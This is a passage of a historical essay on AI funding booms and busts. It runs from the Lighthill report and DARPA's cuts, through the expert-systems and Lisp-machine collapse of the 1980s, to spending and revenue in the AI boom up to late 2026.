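### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that the B in Lighthill's scheme should stand for basic research, which would look for general principles of intelligent behaviour. He argued that without it, automation and brain modelling would run short of new ideas and trained people. But he told the council that Britain had little first-class basic work in AI and that much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1 million. He wanted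 the council to send young researchers to the United States, buy a PDP-10, and support any really able individuals for five to seven years.

Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label". Although Christopher Longuet-Higgins had moved to Edinburgh in 1967 to join Michie's department, he also supported most of the criticism. He thought AI was valuable chiefly for explaining human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for that work. He had some sympathy for Sutherland's case for basic research.

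These replies probably did as much damage as the survey. A council member who distrusted Lighthill's view because he was an outsider could see that one of Michie's own colleagues agreed with much of it. Even the main independent defender of basic AI research thought Britain was doing it badly.

Michie complained that Lighthill had listed the leading Americans among his influences without asking for their views, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robotics work there. He argued that describing AI as the building of robots was as odd as describing aerodynamics as the building of wind tunnels, which engineers use to test theories of flight.

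McCarthy's main objection was similar to Sutherland's. McCarthy thought AI had its own subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, whether in a brain or a machine, and Lighthill's categories had no place for it. For example, experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine mattered more to a chess program's skill than the formula for scoring positions, which Lighthill had assumed was the source of that skill. This was a finding about problem solving, and it was neither an application nor a theory of the brain.

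But McCarthy also admitted that the field had problems. He said too many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and then published the fact without explaining how the program worked. Inventors of general-purpose schemes had made predictions that failed. He thought AI had been "only moderately successful" so far.

In May 1973, Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and ten other researchers in the United States wrote to Flowers about the report. Michie and McCarthy debated Lighthill on BBC television the following month, but the council did not change course.

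### What Britain cut

Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the Lighthill report. The historical note accompanying the text by Lighthill and colleagues describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, although some research continued.

According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. The cut was probably less drastic than that sounds, since Britain had only two main centres to begin with. Other accounts list Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex as the universities where AI research survived. The council also rejected or discouraged proposals whose number can no longer be known, so it is much more certain that funding fell than by how much.

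Edinburgh suffered most. Its robot Freddy could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car, but the project lost its support. In 1974 the university reorganised its AI groups and moved Michie into a small unit of his own. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex the same year.

Some of this might have happened anyway. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the department's administration, left Edinburgh in 1970. His colleagues then quarrelled over who should take over that work and who could use the computers, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group to a separate department. Lighthill claimed in a 1982 letter that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI flourish at Edinburgh. He was not a neutral judge, and in October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

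### The Mansfield Amendment

Lighthill thought that scientists with military sponsors, as in the United States, tended to hide their disagreements, hoping to enlarge the total budget. But by the time he wrote this, Congress had begun to question whether the military should pay for so much university science.

Opposition to the Vietnam War had made military money unpopular on many campuses. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted civilian agencies to fund more basic research. In 1969 Congress added his amendment to the law authorising defence research for fiscal 1970. The amendment barred the Defense Department from funding any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

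The strict rule applied for only one year. For fiscal 1971, Congress required only that the Secretary of Defense consider the research potentially related to a military function, a test almost any computer research could pass. The amendment's more lasting effect was probably on officials, who now had to expect questions about the military value of everything they funded.

ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 for Project MAC, which covered shared computing as well as AI, and about $3 million a year afterwards. This funding came under looser arrangements than those of the 1970s, when the agency, renamed DARPA in 1972, moved towards projects with specified goals and military users.

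George Heilmeier, an engineer who became director of DARPA in 1975, asked researchers what they were trying to do, who would care if they succeeded, how much it would cost, and how anyone could check their progress. He wanted AI groups to work on military tasks such as interpreting sonar signals. J.C.R. Licklider, who had returned in 1974 to run the agency's computing office, warned researchers in 1975 that the agency increasingly wanted a military customer ready to take over the results.

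The agency changed the terms of its funding as well as cutting the amount. A laboratory could keep its total budget and still lose the freedom to choose its research problems. Its leaders would reasonably see that as a loss, but it would not appear in the agency's accounts.

### The Speech Understanding Research programme

ARPA began its Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, two years after the Mansfield Amendment, and spent about $15 million on it over five years. A study group led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University wrote unusually precise targets for the programme. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre developed with Raj Reddy, came closest to meeting them.

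| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many cooperative speakers, talking without pauses between words | Five speakers, talking without pauses |
| Conditions | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20–30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Grammar | Artificial | Artificial, with an average of 33 possible next words |
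| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing | A few times real time at 100 million instructions per second | About 28 million instructions for each second of speech |

To limit the combinatorial explosion, Harpy's programmers combined the grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation rules into a single network before anyone spoke to it. Each path through the network was a permitted sentence.

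1. The system divided the recorded speech into short segments and compared each one with stored sound patterns.
2. It moved through the network one segment at a time, scoring how well each path matched the sounds so far.
3. It dropped every path whose score was well below the best one and continued with the rest.
4. At the end of the recording, it traced the best remaining path back to recover the words.

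The grammar did much to narrow the search by limiting which words could come next. If a speaker can choose any of 1,000 words at each point, there are 10²⁴ possible eight-word sequences. With 33 choices at each point, there are about 1.4 × 10¹². Dropping weak paths narrowed the search further, but could lose the correct sentence if its beginning scored poorly.

Carnegie Mellon's other system, Hearsay-II, understood between 74% and 91% of its test sentences, depending on the grammar. Bolt Beranek and Newman's system understood 44%, and System Development Corporation's understood 24%. The tests differed in difficulty, so the percentages don't rank the systems fairly, but only Harpy clearly met the error target.

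Researchers asked for a follow-on programme, and DARPA refused. The reasons are still somewhat disputed. Harpy's users had to keep to its artificial grammar, which made it useless for ordinary conversation. It took about 80 seconds to process each second of speech on the machine it used, and would have met the computing target only on a far faster one. A much larger vocabulary or freer grammar would have required a much larger network. The target also called for "many" speakers, and Harpy's five arguably fell short.

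Most of these limits were in the original targets, which specified an artificial grammar and assumed a faster computer. So the researchers had a good case that they had done what ARPA asked. But the agency's managers had changed, and Heilmeier wanted something the armed forces could use. Officials may also have hoped all along for more than the study group had written down, such as a system that could take orders from a pilot.

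DARPA let its speech research programme finish and declined to replace it, and large-scale funding for speech research did not return until the 1980s. In a popular version of the story, DARPA felt cheated and cancelled a $3 million annual contract with Carnegie Mellon in 1974, but this is difficult to reconcile with tests that took place in 1976. Three million dollars was also the average yearly cost of the whole programme, split among several contractors, so people retelling the story may have confused the contract with the programme.

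### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. According to many histories, the book ended neural-network research for more than a decade by proving that these networks could not do simple tasks.

The usual example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers 1 if the sum is greater than a threshold t. With inputs of 0 or 1 and weights w₁ and w₂, it must satisfy four conditions:

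- Neither input is on, so the answer is 0: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first is on, so the answer is 1: w₁ > t
- Only the second is on, so the answer is 1: w₂ > t
- Both are on, so the answer is 0: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work.

An extra layer removes the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, and another that both are on. A final unit subtracts the second result from the first, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Researchers in the 1960s knew that layered networks could do this, but they had no good general method for training the middle units.

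Minsky and Papert proved more general results. For instance, a perceptron can compute whether an odd number of its inputs are on only if at least one of the detectors feeding it is connected to every input. They also judged, without proof, that extending the approach to more layers would be "sterile".

*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) follows three American research groups, and the timing of their changes makes it hard to blame everything on Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had trouble training layered networks and moved to adaptive filters, which became useful in telecommunications. Charles Rosen's group at SRI turned to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules, and began building the robot Shakey with ARPA money in 1966. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, continued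 his work but struggled to get funding. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

Minsky and Papert had been circulating their criticisms for several years before their book appeared in 1969, so the criticisms could have influenced sponsors and students well before then. Even so, the training problem gave the Stanford and SRI groups a separate reason to leave neural network research.

Olazaran argues that researchers at the time disagreed about what the proofs meant. The belief that the proofs had shown neural networks to be a dead end became the official history because symbolic AI was becoming the field's main approach, with control over money and appointments. His evidence includes interviews from around two decades later, when neural networks had revived and both sides had reasons to remember the dispute differently. But the revival supports his argument, since researchers returned to layered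 networks in the 1980s without having to overturn any of the theorems.

Papert (1988) mocked the standard history as a fairy tale in which he had been given a role. But he acknowledged that there was some hostility behind *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, and that they had been concerned about money and effort going into misleading applications of neural networks. Competition for funding was therefore part of the dispute from the start. The book probably sped up a decline that had already begun and made it harder to reverse.

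### Disappointment or general cuts?

Comparing AI with neighbouring fields can help separate the causes. If a sponsor cut AI funding because it was disappointed with the field, other research should have kept its money. If the cause was a general change in politics or budgets, fields with no record of broken promises should have been cut too.

In the United States, ARPA's retreat from basic research also affected fields outside AI. In 1972 it handed the National Science Foundation a group of university materials science laboratories that it had supported since 1960, even though by most accounts they were a success. Disappointment with AI mattered more in particular decisions, such as the end of the speech programme, but even there the managers applied a stricter standard than the one the researchers had agreed to.

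The British cut was more specific to AI. The Science Research Council started a large programme in distributed computing in 1977, while basic AI was still out of favour, so it had not turned against computer science in general. A tight budget still affected the decision. Lighthill wrote that Britain, as a poorer country, could not follow the American habit of presenting a united front to sponsors. The dispute over the PDP-10 was about whether to buy an expensive foreign machine for a few researchers. With more money, the council might have bought the computer and never asked for the report.

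## Why did the expert-systems boom of the 1980s end?

Commercial demand for expert systems fell before DARPA cut its funding. Buyers found the software expensive to maintain, and cheap general-purpose computers replaced the specialized machines many had bought to run it. DARPA began cutting its AI research in late 1987, mainly because a new office director thought the field had run out of ideas.

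### How an expert system works

An expert system stores its rules in a knowledge base, and a separate program, the inference engine, works out which of them apply to the case in hand. Suppose a computer manufacturer wants to check its customers' orders, and its engineers supply three rules (an invented example, far simpler than any real system):

1. If an order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
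2. If there is no free slot for a controller, add a second cabinet.
3. If a cabinet has no power supply, add one.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose only cabinet is full. The engine checks the order against the rules, finds that only the first applies, and adds a controller. It then checks the changed order again. The controller has no slot, so the engine adds a cabinet, and on the next pass it adds a power supply. No rule applies after that, so it stops. The engine adds the power supply without needing a rule that links disk drives to power supplies directly.

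This method is called forward chaining. Other systems worked backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would support it and then for the facts those rules required. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, is a well-known example.

Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule responsible. Because the engine was separate from the rules, they could reuse it. Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN to make EMYCIN, an empty "shell" for rules on other subjects. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional.

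### Why companies bought them

XCON, also called R1, was the best advertisement for expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to turn a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a complete list of compatible parts. The first release had only 480 rules. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, textbooks and magazines reported that XCON had shortened delivery times by months, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

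That was DEC's own figure, and XCON had an unusually suitable task. DEC designed the computers, so its engineers could say exactly which parts fitted together, whereas a doctor or a geologist often can't be so definite. There was much less evidence for other systems. When someone at a 1984 conference asked for successes besides R1, McDermott named several but said he didn't know how much money other companies' systems were saving.

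Companies invested heavily anyway. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, estimates that commercial investment was about $1 billion in 1985, when firms such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors were developing systems for their own use. DARPA's main computing programme spent less than a tenth as much that year, so Haigh's description of the boom as a government-funded bubble seems too simple if Senator's estimate is roughly right. But the companies were using ideas and people from university laboratories, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) concludes that AI research had depended largely on public money, mostly from DARPA.

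### Japan, the United States and Britain

Japan's Fifth Generation project prompted other governments to spend more. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning Americans that Japan might take over the computer industry. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, writes that Feigenbaum wanted to scare his readers into action and succeeded in directing money to AI research. Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that stood to gain from it, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

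| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing Initiative | Alvey Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | United States | Britain |
| Began | 1981–82 | 1983 | 1983 |
| Main goal | Computers that could reason and converse, by about 1992 | Machine intelligence, with military systems to prove it | Stronger research and industry in AI, chips, software and speech technology |
| Announced budget | $850 million | About $1 billion over ten years | £350 million over five years, including £200 million from the government |
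| Main result | Parallel computers for logic programs, but no conversing machine | Faster computers and some useful military software, but no general machine intelligence | A revival of British AI research, but few start-ups |

Japan's government spent a little over ¥50 billion on the Fifth Generation project in ten years, roughly $400 million at 1992 exchange rates and less than half the sum that had alarmed other countries. Phillips cites authors who blame the project's failures partly on excessive expectations and a lack of enthusiasm among Japanese researchers. She considers the American fear of imminent Japanese superiority in AI unfounded.

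Alvey combined government and company money and brought AI back into favour in Britain a decade after the Lighthill report. Phillips thinks Alvey's research led to fewer new companies than American research did because starting a company was harder in Britain.

In the United States, two DARPA officials disagreed about how to present the Strategic Computing Initiative. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought it foolish to promise particular applications when the research was so uncertain. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, was willing to promise them. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says this was a large part of why he succeeded in selling the programme to Washington. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the applications as robotic vehicles for the Army, a computer assistant for Air Force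 pilots and battle management software for the Navy.

Cooper expected the applications to draw useful technology out of the research. But DARPA started both at the same time, so contractors had to begin with whatever they could already buy. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Martin Marietta's engineers were so worried about an embarrassing public failure of their self-driving Autonomous Land Vehicle that they avoided many of the new components the programme was producing. The vehicle used money that might have done more good in the research.

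The Navy's software had better results. By 1987 the Pacific Fleet routinely used an expert system to monitor the readiness of its ships. The system could do in ninety minutes what usually took the staff fifteen hours.

### The 1984 warning

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its 1984 conference. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later. In the transcript that he and colleagues published, he supposed that Strategic Computing had collapsed because its vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, every start-up had failed and large companies had lost interest. In this scenario, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects.

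McDermott said that some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", a play on "nuclear winter", the severe cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He was repeating a phrase already in use, and it isn't clear who coined it. He thought the scenario unlikely.

Roger Schank was more pessimistic. He admitted that ten years earlier he had expected to solve certain problems within a decade, but had not solved them. He feared that disappointed company presidents would turn senior defence officials against AI. John McDermott doubted this because he thought disappointed customers would become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some makers of AI machines and software to fail, but thought government funding would probably grow.

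The usual account of this panel is partly wrong. Marvin Minsky was not one of the speakers, although *This week in The History of AI*, for example, credits the warning to him and Schank. One panellist mentioned Minsky only as a fellow guest at a seminar in New York State that week. Schank told the audience that the press was "completely and utterly irrelevant", yet in some versions the predicted collapse spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders.

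### Lisp machines and cheap workstations

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language designed for manipulating symbols. These programs needed a lot of memory and ran slowly on ordinary computers. By 1974, a group at MIT had built a prototype computer designed to run Lisp, and in 1980 its members split between two rival companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI). Both companies' machines had windows, a mouse and excellent programming tools.

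LMI sold about a dozen Lisp machines in its first year, at $100,000 each. Symbolics grew faster and went public in November 1984. By 1986 the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million a year, according to Phillips. Symbolics had 58% of it, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%.

Meanwhile, Sun Microsystems and others were selling general-purpose workstations that could also run Lisp. A Symbolics machine cost about twice as much as a comparable Sun. Phillips considers the Symbolics machine much better for AI programming, but Sun sold to engineers of every kind and could spread its design costs over far more customers. Symbolics was designing its own processors, displays and printers for perhaps a few thousand buyers. It had to cut its prices from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and by 1987 almost everyone who wanted a Symbolics machine already had one.

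Sun was one of several causes. Texas Instruments could afford to lose money on Lisp machines and put pressure on its smaller rivals' prices. Symbolics signed ten-year leases in 1986 for offices it turned out not to need. Tom Knight, one of the Lisp machine's original designers, thought Symbolics' management was mediocre at best, but that the company would probably have struggled even with better managers.

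LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, having raised about $40 million from investors. Symbolics, which had most of the market, dismissed many of its staff but survived until January 1993. The popular claim that a half-billion-dollar industry disappeared in 1987 is hard to accept, because Symbolics survived and Phillips's figure for 1986 is less than half that amount.

### Why the software disappointed its buyers

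Expert-system software had problems of its own, even though it no longer needed a Lisp machine and the companies selling it could therefore have benefited from cheaper computers.

Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. The first rule still adds a separate controller, and the other two may then add a cabinet and a power supply for it. A person who knew about computers would probably notice the mistake, but the program can only apply its rules. Researchers called such systems brittle because their answers became unreliable near the limits of the subject their rules covered.

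An engineer can correct a rule in an expert system by adding an exception. This is easy to check when the system has only a few rules, but when it has thousands, changing one can affect which others apply several steps later, so someone has to test the system again. Products also keep changing, so engineers have to keep updating and testing the rules.

By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. This was probably still worthwhile for DEC. Even at $150,000 per person per year, which seems high for the time, the staff would have cost about $9 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. But a company with smaller savings could not support a group like that. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace experts found that they had to hire specialists to maintain them. Haigh argues that most buyers struggled to build up the skills they needed, and a shortage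 of specialists had driven up wages.

The shells sold badly for a related reason. Most of the cost of an expert system was in collecting the knowledge, and a company that bought an empty shell still had to pay for that. Senator writes that customers wanted finished systems for their own line of business. Gensym's history supports this. Its founders left LMI in 1986 with experience in industrial process-control software, and by the late 1990s Gensym had over 250 employees and annual revenue of $35 million.

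Even an expert system that worked might not save much. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes only a small part of a doctor's time. Large companies usually kept the records an expert system needed in central databases, and a program on a separate Lisp machine was of little use if it could not read those records.

McDermott had imagined every start-up collapsing, which didn't happen, at least not quickly. The four best-known expert-system companies lasted into the late 1990s or longer, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019. The industry may also have been smaller than its reputation suggested. Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by someone who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, says the expert-systems business never grew very large but attracted undue attention.

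### DARPA changes its priorities

Strategic Computing had funding problems before anyone at DARPA decided against AI. The original plan called for $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in each later year. Roland and Shiman report how much the programme actually had.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Actual money available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
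| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

Funding over the four years was about a quarter less than planned. Part of the 1985 shortfall came from moving some chip research to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1986 a new deficit law, the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, forced cuts across the Defense Department. DARPA's leaders also wanted money for anti-tank weapons and an experimental aerospace plane.

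These cuts had little to do with AI's results. Between January and late summer 1986, Strategic Computing's budget for new computer designs fell by more than a third, while its AI budget fell by only 8%, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million.

This changed after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took charge of DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He believed that AI was possible in theory but far from ready, because existing methods did not extend to larger problems and computers were too slow. He thought more money would not produce the missing ideas, and compared the effort to rowing to the moon. Since DARPA's budget was tiny beside IBM's, he thought the agency should wait for a promising trend and then back it.

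Schwartz visited the laboratories and asked researchers to justify their funding. Carnegie Mellon's group prepared a half-hour presentation with measurements of three years' progress in speech, language and autonomous driving. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement, because he saw no new ideas. Feigenbaum, however, felt that Schwartz had treated him fairly.

The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz ended the Autonomous Land Vehicle project and cut funding for expert-systems research from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. But Strategic Computing as a whole received more money in 1988 than in any other year. Schwartz preferred parallel computers, which use many processors at once. He had some grounds for this, since those machines were improving quickly, but he was hardly neutral between the two fields because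 he had helped to design a parallel computer.

In Roland and Shiman's account, the pressure for cuts came from inside DARPA, where Craig Fields, the deputy director for research, pushed Schwartz to cut still more. Schank had predicted that angry companies would cause the cuts. DARPA's cuts came too late to have started the commercial decline. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, and LMI went bankrupt seven months before Schwartz took over. The few million dollars a year that DARPA spent on expert-systems research was also too little to support an industry, although losing government customers did hurt Symbolics.

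### New names and statistical methods

Some companies had begun to avoid the term AI well before the collapse. At the 1984 panel, a man from one of America's fifty largest companies said his group was trying to drop it and replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems". Researchers later avoided the term AI in grant proposals too. Senator mentions "machine intelligence" and "automated cognition" as substitutes, along with existing terms such as "decision support" and "optimization".

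Much of the technology survived under other names. In the 1990s, companies called their encoded rules "business logic", and Oracle and other database firms built rule processing into their products. The old terms became rarer in paper titles. At AAAI's first conference on working applications in 1989, 12 of the 30 papers had "expert" or "knowledge" in the title, compared with 4 of 17 in 1995. Some of the systems described in other terms may still have been rule-based.

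Grants did become harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Conference attendance fell until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. But Haigh has found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. The decline may also have been milder outside the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

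As confidence in hand-written rules declined, more researchers turned to probability. In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, published a book on Bayesian networks, which connect uncertain beliefs to evidence and update them as new evidence arrives. Suppose 1% of machines have a certain fault, and a warning light comes on in 90% of faulty machines and 5% of sound ones. The chance that a machine with its light on is faulty is:

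(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

An expert system with the rule "if the light is on, the machine is faulty" would be wrong about 85% of the time. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their conclusions but calculated it by arbitrary rules. A Bayesian network instead applies the laws of probability to many connected facts at once.

IBM had been using statistics for speech recognition since the 1970s. Fred Jelinek's group counted how often one word followed another in a large collection of text, rather than writing grammar rules. Its program used those frequencies to choose between words that sounded alike. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work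 overnight on each sentence. IBM applied similar methods to translation in the late 1980s, and by about 1992 they were standard in language research.

The statistical approach was already well under way when the AI winter began, so the winter didn't produce it. IBM paid for Jelinek's work because it hoped speech recognition would sell mainframes. It did not call the work AI, so a loss of faith in AI gave it no reason to stop. The winter probably helped the approach spread by making the older methods less attractive to students and sponsors.

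DARPA continued to fund some AI throughout. Schwartz increased the budget for speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests of progress, and for NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle. He also started programmes in machine learning and in neural networks, which were reviving after their decline in the 1960s and 1970s. Robert Simpson, one of DARPA's AI managers, compiled a list of more than eighty AI systems in use or at the prototype stage. The list didn't impress Schwartz, but Simpson's arguments persuaded Fields to restore much of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

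## How does the AI boom since 2012 differ from the earlier ones?

Companies and private investors have paid for most of the AI boom since 2012, whereas government agencies paid for machine translation and for most AI research in the 1960s. Customers now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI products, and the products are still improving quickly. But this boom relies more than the earlier ones on debt and on suppliers and customers investing in each other. AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, though by early December none of the largest technology companies appeared to have cut its spending plans in response.

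### ImageNet, AlphaGo and ChatGPT

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built to test image recognition. In the 2012 contest, programs learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses about what each new photograph showed. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with many layers, which they had trained for about a week on two graphics chips made for video games. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team.

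The contest was meant for specialists, but technology companies employed people who understood the result. Within months the three researchers auctioned their new company, which had no products, and Google reportedly won with a bid of $44 million. CB Insights, a firm that tracks start-ups, counted about $280 million in funding for AI start-ups in 2011 and $2.4 billion in 2015.

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. The match probably affected investment most in China, where about 280 million people watched it, according to the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. CB Insights put global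 funding for AI start-ups at $15.2 billion that year, with 48% going to Chinese companies. The firm revised its counts between editions, so its figures give only an approximate measure of growth since 2015.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during a downturn in technology investment. Stanford University's AI Index reported that private investment in AI fell by 27% in 2022, and it fell again in 2023. But investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from about $3 billion to $25.2 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly committed another $10 billion in January 2023.

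Capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, took longer to rise. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet together spent roughly $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, according to their accounts. Figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) imply about $250 billion for 2024. The four companies now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026.

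### What companies spend and earn in late 2026

The table combines the plans Fitzgerald collected with third-quarter results from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report, and from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex.

| Company | 2026 capex plan, January | 2026 capex plan, October | Capex, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
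|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |

Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary servers, so the totals overstate spending on AI. But over the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' capex almost exactly matched the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the same months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than the companies spent on capex. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in that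 period of 2025.

Anthropic's revenue figures are fairly reliable because the company had to file them with regulators before listing its shares in November. It reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to September 30, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

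Anthropic's annualised revenue of $71 billion at the end of September was close to its rate for the whole third quarter, which suggests the figure wasn't the result of one good month. The company's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That leaves about $17 billion for the third quarter, equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to have a year of positive free cash flow until 2030.

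OpenAI's figures are less certain. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said publicly that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

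In September Axios had put the figure near $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. That number may have been a forecast, because The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year.

The benefits are harder to find among the companies that buy AI. The share of American firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the US Census Bureau's survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

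### How this boom compares with the earlier ones

| | Machine translation | Expert systems | Since 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main payers | US government agencies | Companies, DARPA and other governments | Technology companies and investors |
| Paying customers | Few outside the sponsoring agencies | Yes, in a small market | Yes, about $130 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic combined |
| Debt and mutual investment | Little or none | Some, on a small scale | Extensive |
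| Capability when money was cut | Little practical improvement | Improving in some areas, but systems hard to extend | No general cut so far, and capability still rising |

The expert-systems boom is the closest precedent, since companies paid for much of it in the hope of a commercial return, but it was far smaller. Senator estimated commercial AI investment in 1985 at $1 billion, or about $3 billion in today's money. Five technology companies (the four above and Oracle) now spend about $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

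Today's products also spread more easily than expert systems, which needed new rules for each task. One large language model can draft contracts, write software and answer customers' questions with little preparation by the buyer. This helps explain how the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year grew from about 1,500 in 2025 to more than 11,900 by September 2026. But corporate buyers in 1985 were enthusiastic about expert systems too, and many gave up on them once they had to maintain them. Revenue shows that customers want to try AI, but the share of firms reporting an effect on earnings has stayed flat, which is a reason to doubt that all customers will keep paying.

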